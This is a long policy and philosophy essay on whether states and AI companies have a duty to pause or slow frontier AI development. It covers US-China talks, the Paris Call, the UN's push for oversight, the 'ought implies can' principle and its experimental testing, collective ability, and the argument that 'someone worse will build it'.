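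The Chinese government set out its terms more fully in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It wanted AI to remain under human control, but also insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and objected to exclusive blocs and technological barriers. From that point of view, a slowdown that froze an American lead and kept the export controls would look like one more barrier. This helps explain why China called the American campaign for pacing a "Cold War tactic". It also suggests that, in return for a limit, China would want better access to chips, which the September talks did not cover.

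Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for the US and China to cooperate on shared weaknesses, such as cybersecurity. AI agents that break into computers endanger both countries, whoever built them.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

More governments have signed statements about frontier AI than have limited it. On 9 November, six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The call stayed open for signature, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain,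 Japan and Sierra Leone.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed Macron's Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although Bessent took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

The signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is close to claim 5. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of results. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training, but they accept independent evaluators only "where appropriate". The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

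Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The signatories offer some inspection, but they set no limit on speed and no date for agreeing on one.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set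 up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

A treaty on speed would need such methods, though Guterres did not call for one. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which gives all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue where they can discuss it. Neither can order a state to do anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

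### Citizens, rivals and a powerful council

Even a government that cared only about its own citizens could have a strong reason to slow AI, at least if its rivals slowed too. Slowing could hurt those citizens economically, and Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI will reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. But a catastrophe would kill citizens too. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point would save 3.4 million American lives in expectation.

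A state's special duty to its own citizens doesn't cancel its duty not to endanger foreigners. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not endanger the neighbours' children to give their own an advantage.

Supporters of the race often see an American lead over China as a safeguard in itself. If one country is going to gain decisive power from AI, they want it to be a democracy. Amodei shares enough of this worry to accept that the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. A lead does protect against domination by a rival, but it also gives China a reason to hurry and leaves everyone exposed to an American system that its makers cannot control.

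A country can agree to slow AI development without giving up its lead. If the United States and China both advanced at half their present speed, a six-month gap between them would become a year. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under the halt they propose. So an American government that values its lead has more reason to seek a verified limit on speed than a halt. China has the opposite incentive, because a speed limit would keep it behind for longer, so the United States would probably have to offer it something in exchange.

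A body strong enough to enforce either agreement could abuse its power. Scher and colleagues grant that governments could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who shares their view of how close and how powerful superintelligence is, but others will find the abuse of surveillance much more plausible than that outcome.

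The reply also doesn't show that the council would be fair. Two states would make rules for everyone and could use those rules to keep other countries dependent on them. If they did, the council would fail Kahn's test of legitimacy.

Some features of the draft reduce the danger. Owners would keep their chips, inspectors could not carry data away, and the council could add members. But both governments would have to agree to lift the limits, so a halt could outlast the reasons for it. An expiry date would prevent that, but each side might then prepare in secret for the day the race resumed.

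### States without frontier developers

Most states have no frontier developer to regulate, but some supply things the AI race depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most AI chips. If those who contribute to a danger owe more than bystanders, as Kahn argues, the Netherlands and Taiwan owe a good deal. The Dutch government has signed the Paris Call, but its control over export licences matters more. It could license sales of ASML's machines only to countries that accept inspections. Doing so alone would expose the Netherlands to retaliation from much larger countries, so it first has to organise the other suppliers.

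States with large markets can also influence developers by restricting sales. The European Union could bar companies from selling frontier models to its 450 million people unless inspectors had checked how the companies trained them. A developer could give up those customers, but its investors would notice the lost revenue. Britain and Canada, which train many of the researchers the laboratories hire, could protect those who come home to report what they have seen.

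Norway has influence through diplomacy and money. Its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were asking for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Norway also profits from the AI race because its sovereign wealth fund owns shares in American technology companies. It could vote those shares in favour of outside inspection and published terms for slowing down.

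States with none of this influence can still refuse to host AI companies that move to avoid restrictions. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years. A country that offered cheap power and no inspections to companies leaving the United States could shorten that time. Turning these companies away means giving up jobs and tax revenue, a real sacrifice for a poor country.

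Countries that make this sacrifice are owed something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed something similar for AI, with regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said there that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Her demand conflicts with a treaty that would let American and Chinese inspectors approve everyone's larger training runs, unless countries such as hers also have a say in the rules.

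## Whether "ought implies can" defeats pause proposals

Many people think that the United States and China will never agree to limit and inspect each other's AI development. If that is true, it may seem that nobody has a duty to bring about such an agreement. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

He gave three reasons in the same sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The last two are reasons to think a pause undesirable, and they would be just as good if every government could pause tomorrow. Only the first bears on whether a pause is feasible, and only if we also assume that authoritarian states would carry on while democracies stopped.

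A pause could be undesirable but feasible, or desirable but infeasible. Someone who thinks that a pause would be the best thing that could happen might still have to give up on it, for this reason:

1. An agent has a duty only to do what it can do.
2. No company, state or group can bring about a pause across the whole field.
3. So no company, state or group has a duty to bring one about.

The "ought implies can" argument against a pause is powerful because it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so someone who shares all of Hubinger's fears could accept it. Its supporters can add that a failed attempt to pause might just give the lead to less careful developers.

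### What the principle rules out

The argument's first premise is the principle that "ought implies can". Vranas (2007) derives it in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* from three claims. Anyone who has a duty to do something has a reason to do it. A reason to act is always a reason for an action open to the agent. An action is open to an agent only if the agent can do it. It follows that nobody has a duty to do something they can't do, such as lift a truck with their bare hands.

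Vranas admits that the premise that people have reasons to do only what they can do may be more controversial than "ought implies can" itself. It is not absurd to think that a paralysed man who sees a child drowning has a reason to save her but can't act on it.

Vranas uses "can" to mean that the agent has both the ability and the opportunity. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity is a situation in which the agent can use those abilities. A chess player may be able to beat an opponent who usually wins, but she cannot beat someone who refuses to play.

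What an agent can do also changes over time. Vranas describes a student who promised to hand in a paper by 9 am, went to the cinema instead, and has nothing to hand in at 8:57. On his view, she no longer has a duty to hand in a paper by nine. This seems to let people escape their duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them. Vranas replies that a new duty usually replaces the old one. A debtor who is robbed ten minutes before a payment is due has to repay the money as soon as she can. A man who boards a plane to Seattle half an hour before his wedding in Boston owes his bride at least an apology.

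To show that the old duty ends, Vranas imagines that you have left a friend's rare book in a distant country and promised to return it by nine this morning. At 8:30 you can buy the only other copy, which would suit your friend almost as well. You clearly have to buy it. But you don't have to deliver both copies, so your duty to return the original must already have ended. An opponent could answer that buying the other copy is just the best way to make up for a duty you are about to break.

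A company that has promised so much to investors and suppliers that it cannot slow down would be in the student's position. Its duty to slow down might lapse, but it would then have to renegotiate its contracts, and it might deserve blame for signing them.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denies that inability cancels a duty. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) report in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* that, on his view, "ought" only conversationally implies "can". If you tell a stranded driver that there is a garage round the corner, you suggest that it is open, but what you said is still true if it is closed. Similarly, if you tell people that they ought to do something, you usually suggest that they can, because your advice would otherwise be useless. The suggestion disappears when you are criticising rather than advising, so a professor can still tell a student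 at 8:57 that she ought to hand in her paper by nine, even if she no longer can. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that many people find this unfair, "but I think that's the way morality is", he said in the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016).

This disagreement matters less than it seems to for anyone deciding what to do next. If a pause is impossible, Sinnott-Armstrong can still say that the developers are failing in a duty, but he would have no more reason than Vranas to advise them to pause. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) treats the truth of the principle as dependent on context, and one argument it presents for the principle is that nobody can rationally deliberate about impossible actions. So people who want to recommend a pause, and not just criticise those who fail to pause, have to challenge the claim that nobody can bring one about.

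### What people say about impossible duties

Several researchers have tested whether ordinary people accept that "ought implies can." Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight online experiments in the United States, with about forty participants for each version of a story. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown at the airport, but a car accident leaves him physically unable to. Participants chose among four statements about whether Walter was obligated to pick Brown up and whether he was able to, and 80% chose the one that said he was obligated but unable. When the cause was clinical depression instead of an accident, 88% chose the equivalent answer.

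Other stories gave similar results. In one, a lifeguard could reach only one of two drowning swimmers, and 93% of 41 participants said she had a duty to rescue both but was unable to. In another, no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl, but 95% still said that the only man nearby ought to save her. People judged blame differently. The last experiment used Walter's accident again, and 85% of one group said he was obligated but unable, while 97% of another group said he was unable and not to blame.

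In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) varied the reason a person could not keep a promise. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants read both versions and rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon.

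When Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed, but when his car had broken down, 68% disagreed. A second experiment used only stories in which the inability was not the agent's fault. Judgements about what the agent ought to do still correlated with judgements of blame rather than ability. A third experiment found the same pattern for moral duties, but not for what people ought to do to satisfy their own desires.

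These results are hard to reconcile. Most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants held Walter to his promise after his accident, whereas most of Chituc's released Adams from his after the breakdown. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the wording of the answers caused the difference. A reader who thinks that the accident ended Walter's obligation could still choose "Obligated, but not able", because it fits a story in which a man makes a promise and then has an accident.

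With the original wording, 88% of their participants chose that answer. When they changed the options to "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5% said Walter was obligated. In another study, they asked 31 people who had chosen the original answer whether they meant Walter was still obligated after the accident, and 23 said no.

When Kurthy and colleagues put a clearer question to new participants, 126 out of 127 said that Walter had no duty to keep his promise. The majorities were smaller when lives were at stake, with 79% saying that the lifeguard had no duty to rescue both swimmers and 73% saying that a man who was suddenly paralysed had no duty to save a drowning girl. Some of those who disagreed explained that the person still had to do something else. The one participant who said that Walter still had a duty to keep his promise thought that he should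 send word and find someone to take his place.

Kurthy and colleagues did not test stories like the one in which Adams stays at home, but they suspect that participants found his behaviour bizarre and misread the question. In *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"* (2017), Turri proposed that an "ought" claim both describes a duty and encourages someone to act, and that only the encouragement is pointless when the person can't act. In *Recent experimental work on "ought" implies "can"* (2019), Semler and Henne still concluded that the evidence counts against the idea that "ought" entails or presupposes "can".

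Experiments like these can test claims about the meaning of words. Henne and colleagues compare "ought" with "bachelor". If competent speakers readily agreed that Pat is a bachelor but not male, that would be strong evidence that bachelors need not be male. But Vranas thinks two concepts can be necessarily connected in a way that takes some thought to see, so a survey might miss the connection. Even a unanimous survey would only establish how people use a word, not what duties they have.

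The participants also judged only individuals, not groups. Most of these individuals could do nothing about their situation, and the participants were not asked about anyone who could act but would rather not. The result about Adams staying at home therefore matters most for AI, but it is also among the least secure. If it holds up, the public may not accept "we can't pause now" from a company or state that made itself unable to pause.

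### Six meanings of "cannot"

Walter cannot drive to the airport because he is in hospital. People who say that nobody can pause AI may mean something different by "can", and some of the things they might mean would not cancel a duty.

On Vranas's view, lacking the power to do something cancels the obligation to do it. Anthropic has no authority over OpenAI's computers, so it could not stop OpenAI's training however hard it tried.

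Lack of knowledge cancels a duty only if the agent doesn't know how to do what the duty requires. Vranas says that someone who doesn't know the rules of chess cannot play it, even if she could move the pieces correctly by accident. But a player who wrongly thinks her opponent is too strong can still beat him. Similarly, inspectors who don't know how to detect secret research cannot yet enforce a ban on it, but diplomats who merely doubt that China would sign a treaty may still be able to negotiate one. The philosopher Yishai Cohen points out that people can also have good evidence that they can do something when they can't. A government might therefore be right, given its evidence, to seek a pause that turns out to have been impossible.

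People can break the law, so an act can be illegal and still be possible. Antitrust law may give companies a good reason not to sign a private agreement to pause, but it doesn't make them unable to pause, and Congress can change it.

A company or state that would suffer heavy losses by pausing is still able to pause. Vranas counts people as able to do something even if they would die doing it. People may have no duty to do something that would kill them, but "ought implies can" doesn't explain why. The philosopher Robert Stern argues that the principle is too weak to settle how far our duties extend. Companies can bear some losses for safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to act in line with its mission.

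Low probability is also different from inability. A judge is very unlikely to start dancing in the middle of a trial, but she is able to. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, rule a proposal out. Soft constraints, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, make success less likely, and people can change them over time. To compare proposals that break no hard constraint, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith ask how likely an agent would be to succeed if it tried.

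Suppose there is a 10% chance that Washington will seriously try to get a pause and, independently, a 10% chance that Beijing will. If both try, they have a 60% chance of success, and otherwise they have none. The overall chance of a pause is then 0.6%, but it rises to 6% if Washington tries. A pause with a 0.6% chance could reasonably be called infeasible, but the chance is that low mainly because neither government is likely to try. Whether a pause is feasible therefore depends on whether we mean feasible for one government or for both together.

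Finally, "cannot" might mean "is unwilling to". David Estlund argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) that unwillingness is not a form of inability. On his account, you are able to do something if you would tend to succeed as long as you tried and didn't give up. He imagines a selfish man called Bill who says he can't bring himself to be less selfish. This doesn't excuse Bill, even if everyone in the queue behind him is just as selfish. A company whose board won't vote to slow down is in the same position, even if every other board is equally reluctant.

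Some psychological obstacles, such as a severe phobia, may make a person unable to act, since she might try as hard as she can to overcome them and fail. Commercial pressure doesn't make a company unable to pause in this way. OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026, while under as much pressure as its rivals.

However, one agent's unwillingness can make another agent unable to act, as when a chess player can't play because the opponent refuses. Bessent's remark in September that Americans can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" is an argument of this kind. The United States could still pause alone, but it could not bring about a pause by both countries, and China could make the same argument about the United States.

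### Whether a group can do what its members won't

If each government can say that it is unable to bring about a pause because the other is unwilling, both seem to have an excuse, even though only their unwillingness prevents the pause. In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund describes a patient who will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Cutting without stitching would only make the death more painful. Both doctors would rather play golf, and neither would help even if the other did. Slice should not operate, since Patch won't be there, and Patch has nothing to stitch. But the two of them clearly could have saved the patient.

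In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe explains when a group does have an excuse. Suppose a demonstration was too small to get good news coverage. The people who stayed away may be able to say that there would have been too few even if all of them had tried to come, which would be a good excuse for the group.

Wringe contrasts this with a boat that starts taking on water close to land. The crew can get it ashore if the passengers who can swim jump out, but one swimmer jumping out would not be enough, and there is no time to organise. If all the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers cannot say they were unable to save them.

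By this test, the developers and their governments have no excuse, because the field would pause if they all tried to pause it.

Lawford-Smith objects that the "can" in "ought implies can" applies only to things that are able to try, and she thinks only agents can try. Wringe answers that several people can lift a rock together without forming an agent. Collins agrees with him about abilities, though her own case against group duties rests on decisions. She cites the philosopher Barbara Vetter's example of a pianist and a flautist who together have the ability to play a duet. Collins thinks they have this ability even if they have never met.

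The philosopher Felix Pinkert sets a stricter standard. As Wringe presents it, several agents can do something together immediately only if exactly one way of doing it stands out and each agent believes her own part is necessary. They can also have the ability indirectly, if they can take a first step that would put them in a position to take the next, and so on until they succeed. But they have to believe that each step will lead to the next.

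Held's subway passengers meet the standard for being able to act together immediately, but AI developers don't, because no single plan for a pause stands out. The developers might still be able to pause indirectly, by first agreeing on how to measure computing power, then publishing audited figures, and then accepting a limit. But if executives don't believe that the early steps would lead to a pause, then on Pinkert's account the developers cannot pause together.

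Wringe thinks this makes belief too important. Rescuers might save a whole drowning crew one person at a time, though none thought at the start that they could save everyone. If they would also have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, their success was not a fluke, and it seems they were able to do it all along. Individuals cannot use a failure of imagination as an excuse either. Suppose Wringe has promised his son a birthday present from a trip abroad, but it never occurs to him that he has a free half-day for shopping. He could have bought the present, and he should have realized he had time.

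He also points out that if beliefs mattered in this way, people could reduce a group's duties by spreading pessimism. An executive who convinced everyone that a pause was hopeless would free them all, himself included, from any duty to work for one. A serious duty should not be that easy to escape. The pessimists may still be right about the odds, but a prominent person who calls a pause infeasible may make it less likely by saying so, and therefore owes the public a fuller explanation than Amodei's one sentence.

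Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, treats joint ability as a relation between agents. Pinkert and Wringe both assign it to a plurality of agents, which Albertzart thinks is a mistake because having an ability means being able to choose whether to use it, and a plurality has no single will to choose with. High odds of success are not enough either. If enough hopeless darts players throw at a board, somebody will almost certainly hit the bull's eye, but that doesn't give the players the ability to hit it.

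She also allows that agents can have an ability indirectly, by forming a group agent that can do what they want done. The United States and China might have this kind of ability, since they could create a council with the power to pause AI development. In *What Can We Do?* (2025), Wringe argues that a kind of collective regret can be appropriate even when no existing agent could have prevented a harm, provided that people could have formed a suitable one.

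A group can do what its members could do but won't, in the same sense that Slice and Patch could have saved their patient. The members' unwillingness matters a great deal when forecasting what the group will do, but it does not excuse the group at all.

### Three proposals

These distinctions give different results for different proposals.

| Proposal | Who is unable, and in which sense | Other obstacles | Does a duty to make it possible survive? |
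|---|---|---|---|
| One company halts the field | The company, which has no power over its rivals | Few that matter, since even a willing company would fail | Yes. It can publish its terms and ask for a law |
| Developers in democratic countries limit their pace | No company can limit the others, but together they have the power | No agreed measure of pace, antitrust law, lost revenue, unwillingness | Yes, and companies and governments can start now |
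| The US and China agree a verified pause | Neither state has power over the other, and neither knows how to detect all secret research | High cost, low odds, unwillingness | Yes, for both states |

The "ought implies can" objection succeeds against the idea that one company must halt the field, since no company can do that alone. But it doesn't affect a company's duty to slow its own work, which the company can do whenever it likes.

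The "ought implies can" objection is weakest against a limit on developers in democratic countries. The closest thing to a real inability is the lack of a measure on which to base the limit, but companies could start with a crude one, such as the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. A law could remove the antitrust problem. The remaining obstacles are cost and reluctance. But the limit would not bind Chinese developers, so it could slow frontier AI development only until they caught up.

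The two governments could not yet enforce a ban on all AI research, but they could start with a ban on large training runs, which inspectors can check more easily. Each government can be responsible for a pause that its companies carry out. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, gives the similar example of an accountant who is responsible for getting a company's tax return in by five o'clock, even if her assistant files it.

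Amodei's own plan includes coordination with China and a limit on pace, so he cannot think coordination is impossible. To argue that a pause is impossible, he would have to explain why a slower pace is achievable. He could answer that a pause requires everyone to give up more. That makes agreement less likely, but a pause would probably be easier to verify than a speed limit.

In all three cases, some agent can still work to make the outcome possible. Gilabert calls duties to do so dynamic duties. They include duties to organise other agents and duties a state can fulfil alone, such as funding research into verification.

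The fact that nobody can pause the field now does not show that a pause will always be impossible. To show that working towards one is a waste of effort, a defender of the objection would have to show that no available step would raise the chance of a pause later. The danger of handing the lead to less careful developers is a good reason for a company or country not to stop first, but not a reason to refuse to negotiate a pause that would begin only when the others were ready.

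### The claim of impossibility in 2022 and 2026

The belief that nobody can coordinate a slowdown predates the present AI race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described how people who feared that AI might kill everyone had reacted to the idea of slowing it down. Some had spent over a decade trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, yet dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious because it meant coordinating a lot of people. Grace thought they were judging the two projects by different standards.

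She answered them with a list of valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or for ethical reasons. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though these might make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to abstain. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic pressure can also be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

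Grace also argued that people can coordinate without a world government or a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People all over the world avoid eating sand because they know it would do them no good. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more beautiful, because it would look odd.

These examples show that people don't inevitably build whatever is profitable, but they give less reason to expect a pause in AI. Avoiding sand is like the version of the invented race in which each lab would lose more than 800 in a catastrophe, so no lab wants to race anyway. Cloning offers nothing like the quick profits or military advantage that governments and companies expect from AI. The strep A ban is a precedent for a pause, but it may also have delayed a vaccine that would have saved many lives.

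Her comment on how people reason about pressure has held up better. She suspected that people who worry about AI treat any pressure, however small, as if it were unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay. If an extra year of safety research would be valuable, someone who calls a pause infeasible because China would eventually break it is making this mistake.

In 2022, a common objection was that even AI professors would be practically impossible to convince of the danger. By August 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow down, and within weeks the heads of rival companies were publicly endorsing a slower pace. OpenAI's pauses showed that a leading company could stop some of its work and survive. The US and Chinese governments now have a channel for reporting AI incidents, though neither has offered to slow down.

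Other changes have made a pause harder. Companies have far more money at stake than in 2022, so stopping would cost them more. AI systems also do much more of the research, which makes a pause harder to verify. If governments put off work on verification until nobody can verify a pause, they will be unable to agree to one, much as Adams, still at home at 11:45, was unable to get to lunch by noon.

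## What each party owes when the others will not act

Suppose a frontier developer has published its terms for slowing down, admitted outside evaluators and asked for a law that would bind everyone, but its rivals keep racing. The developer cannot slow the whole field alone, but it can still choose its own speed. Similarly, a government whose rivals refuse to negotiate can still limit the companies inside its borders.

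### Four ways to respond

A company could slow down even if its rivals do not. Two drivers racing through a village each owe it to the residents to brake, even if the other keeps speeding. Braking alone also does some good, because one speeding car is less dangerous than two. The usual objection is that a company that falls behind loses revenue, staff and any influence over the companies ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that pausing alone could set a company back by years without making anyone safer.

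Alternatively, a company could keep racing while it seeks an agreement. OpenAI's policy chief took roughly this position in September 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that "no company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone" and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, while OpenAI kept building. The argument for this course is that a company at the frontier can offer to slow down if its rivals do too, but has nothing left to trade once it has stopped. The weakness is that a company that never intended to slow down could behave in exactly the same way.

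A company in the lead can take a middle course by slowing down until its nearest rival has almost caught up, while never letting a less careful developer get in front.

Finally, the company could stop training frontier models, though it could still sell the ones it has or study their safety. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 75% when three labs race and 53% when two do, so one lab's withdrawal might help a good deal. But the comparison assumes that the departing lab's staff and chips do not move to the remaining labs.

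The choice between these courses depends on predictions about what rivals will do. It also depends on what the company itself will do later, and that makes the ethics harder.

### The professor who will not write the review

Professor Procrastinate has to decide whether to comment on a graduate student's paper before a job talk. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the student will get a first-rate job offer if the professor agrees and writes the comments. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no offer. She can write the comments, but if she agrees, she won't. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the case famous in 1986, adapting an earlier one by Holly Smith.

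Possibilists think the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think she ought to decline, because things would in fact go better if she declined.

Both views have awkward results. Possibilists tell the professor to agree even though this will lead to the worst outcome, however bad it is. They reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and also a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write them. Actualists seem to let her off too easily, since her own laziness excuses her. The simplest version of their view also implies both that she ought to decline and that she ought to agree and write the comments, but she cannot do both.

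Clearly, a friend who knows the professor well should advise her to decline. Actualists take this as support for their view. Possibilists answer that good advice is not always true. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left.

An AI company faces the professor's choice when it plans to stay at the frontier until AI becomes really dangerous and then use its lead to slow down. That may be the best course open to it. But if its board would give in to investors when the time came, staying in the race is like agreeing to write the comments. A possibilist can still say that the company ought to stay and then slow down, while an actualist will say that it ought not to stay. A company that defends staying at the frontier on the grounds that it could slow down later therefore owes the public some evidence that it would.

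Holly Smith came to think that a future option matters only if the agent would carry it out when the time came, provided they wanted to now. On that view, a company can add to its options by limiting its own future choices. If it gives an outside evaluator the authority to stop its training runs, it no longer has to rely on its own resolve to stop them.

Most writers on the professor assume there is a fact about what she would do. *Probabilism* develops a third position for people who think free choices require an open future. In practice, a board deciding whether to trust its successors can rely only on probabilities.

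### When the failure would be someone else's

The professor is at fault if she agrees to give the student comments and then doesn't, but if a company slows down and the field does not, its rivals are at fault. This difference removes much of the disagreement between actualists and possibilists. Possibilists ignore the professor's laziness because she can overcome it. A company cannot overcome its rivals' unwillingness in the same way, so even a possibilist should treat their refusal as part of the company's situation. If slowing alone would do more harm than good, neither view recommends it.

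A company can't excuse its failure to slow down just by pointing to the others. Robert Goodin explains why in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012). Other people's unwillingness can excuse you from your part in a joint venture only if you are genuinely willing to do your part if they do theirs, so when everyone is unwilling, nobody is excused.

Suppose only one of three developers would slow down if the other two did. Only that developer can fairly say that its rivals prevented a joint slowdown, though all three may tell the press the same thing.

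Goodin's excuse releases a willing company only from doing its part in a joint slowdown that isn't going to happen. It doesn't permit the company to keep racing, just as a stranger on the beach who can't lift the boat alone need not try, but still may not climb on top of it. To justify racing, the company needs a further argument that its own racing does no harm or prevents something worse.

### "If we stop, someone worse will do it"

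The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue it with much more zeal. Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge actions by their results, were too quick to conclude that George must take the job. AI developers who say that someone worse would replace them are in effect claiming to be George, and their claim has four parts that we can check:

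- If the company stopped, somebody else would build what it was going to build.
- They would do so soon.
- They would be more dangerous.
- The company's own racing does not speed them up.

Stopping can lower the risk of catastrophe even when a somewhat more dangerous replacement is likely. Suppose a company thinks its next system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a rival's version would have a 5% chance. If the company stops and the rival is 70% likely to build the system instead, the risk falls from 4% to 3.5%. Stopping raises the risk only if the rival is more than 80% likely to build it. If the rival's version were twice as dangerous as the company's, the threshold would be 50%.

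Even this calculation favors the company too much, because it assumes that only one of the two systems gets built. George's replacement can take the job only if George leaves it vacant, but a rival AI developer can build its system whether or not the company builds one. If the rival will build its system anyway, the company's system adds to the danger, unless building it first would somehow make the rival's system safer or prevent it from being built.

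Even a temporary delay is worth something. If a replacement arrives a year later, researchers get an extra year to study existing systems.

A company that argues its replacement would be more dangerous has to say who would replace it. If Anthropic stopped, another American company might take the lead before any Chinese one did, so a comparison with China would not be enough. The comparison should rest on things outsiders can check, such as which companies admit evaluators and which have stopped a training run. Developers are poor judges of this themselves, since if two of them each think the other is less careful, at least one is wrong.

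The claim that racing does not speed up rivals is probably the weakest. A leader shows its followers what is possible, and followers can copy its methods or train on its models' answers. The newsletter post *America First* cites researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what drives progress at the Chinese company Moonshot, and concludes that slowing American developers would probably also slow open models from the rest of the world. The post calls this speculation, but a company that relies on the replacement argument still needs evidence that its racing does not speed up rivals, beyond the assertion that "they will do it anyway."

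### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei makes a related argument about countries. He argues that democracies must stay ahead of China, so he thinks slowing is safe only as far as the American lead allows. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he also considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

The size of the lead over China depends on what one measures. Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. According to an analysis reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, China's Huawei will have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that these laboratories could catch up in around six months if the United States paused.

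Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese AI partly to smuggled chips and to American computing power that Chinese laboratories use through data centres abroad. Anthropic wants Washington to protect America's lead in chips, so it has a reason to stress these routes. But if Anthropic is right, part of China's speed depends on American technology, and Washington could lengthen America's lead by closing the routes and spend the extra time on safety.

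In the simplest case, where the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, the leader can delay the frontier by exactly the length of its lead. If the leader is six months ahead and stops completely, the follower catches up in six months. If the leader continues at half speed instead, the follower catches up in twelve months, during which the leader makes six months' worth of progress. Either way, the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been. If the follower slowed to half speed once it had nobody to copy, a complete stop could last twelve months before the follower caught up.

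The leader can use its lead time only once. Amodei's case for slowing now is that current models finally have enough in common with dangerous ones to be worth studying. One argument for waiting is that researchers could learn more from later models. But a leader that saves its lead time for a more dangerous moment may keep putting off the slowdown, like Professor Procrastinate, and a rival may catch up before the leader has used any of it.

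In one respect, companies behind the leader have more room to slow down than the leader does, though they sometimes talk as if they had less. If the company in third place slows, nobody worse takes the lead as a result, and the leader has one less rival pressing it. The third-place company may lose customers, but it can't claim that its racing keeps a responsible company in the lead.
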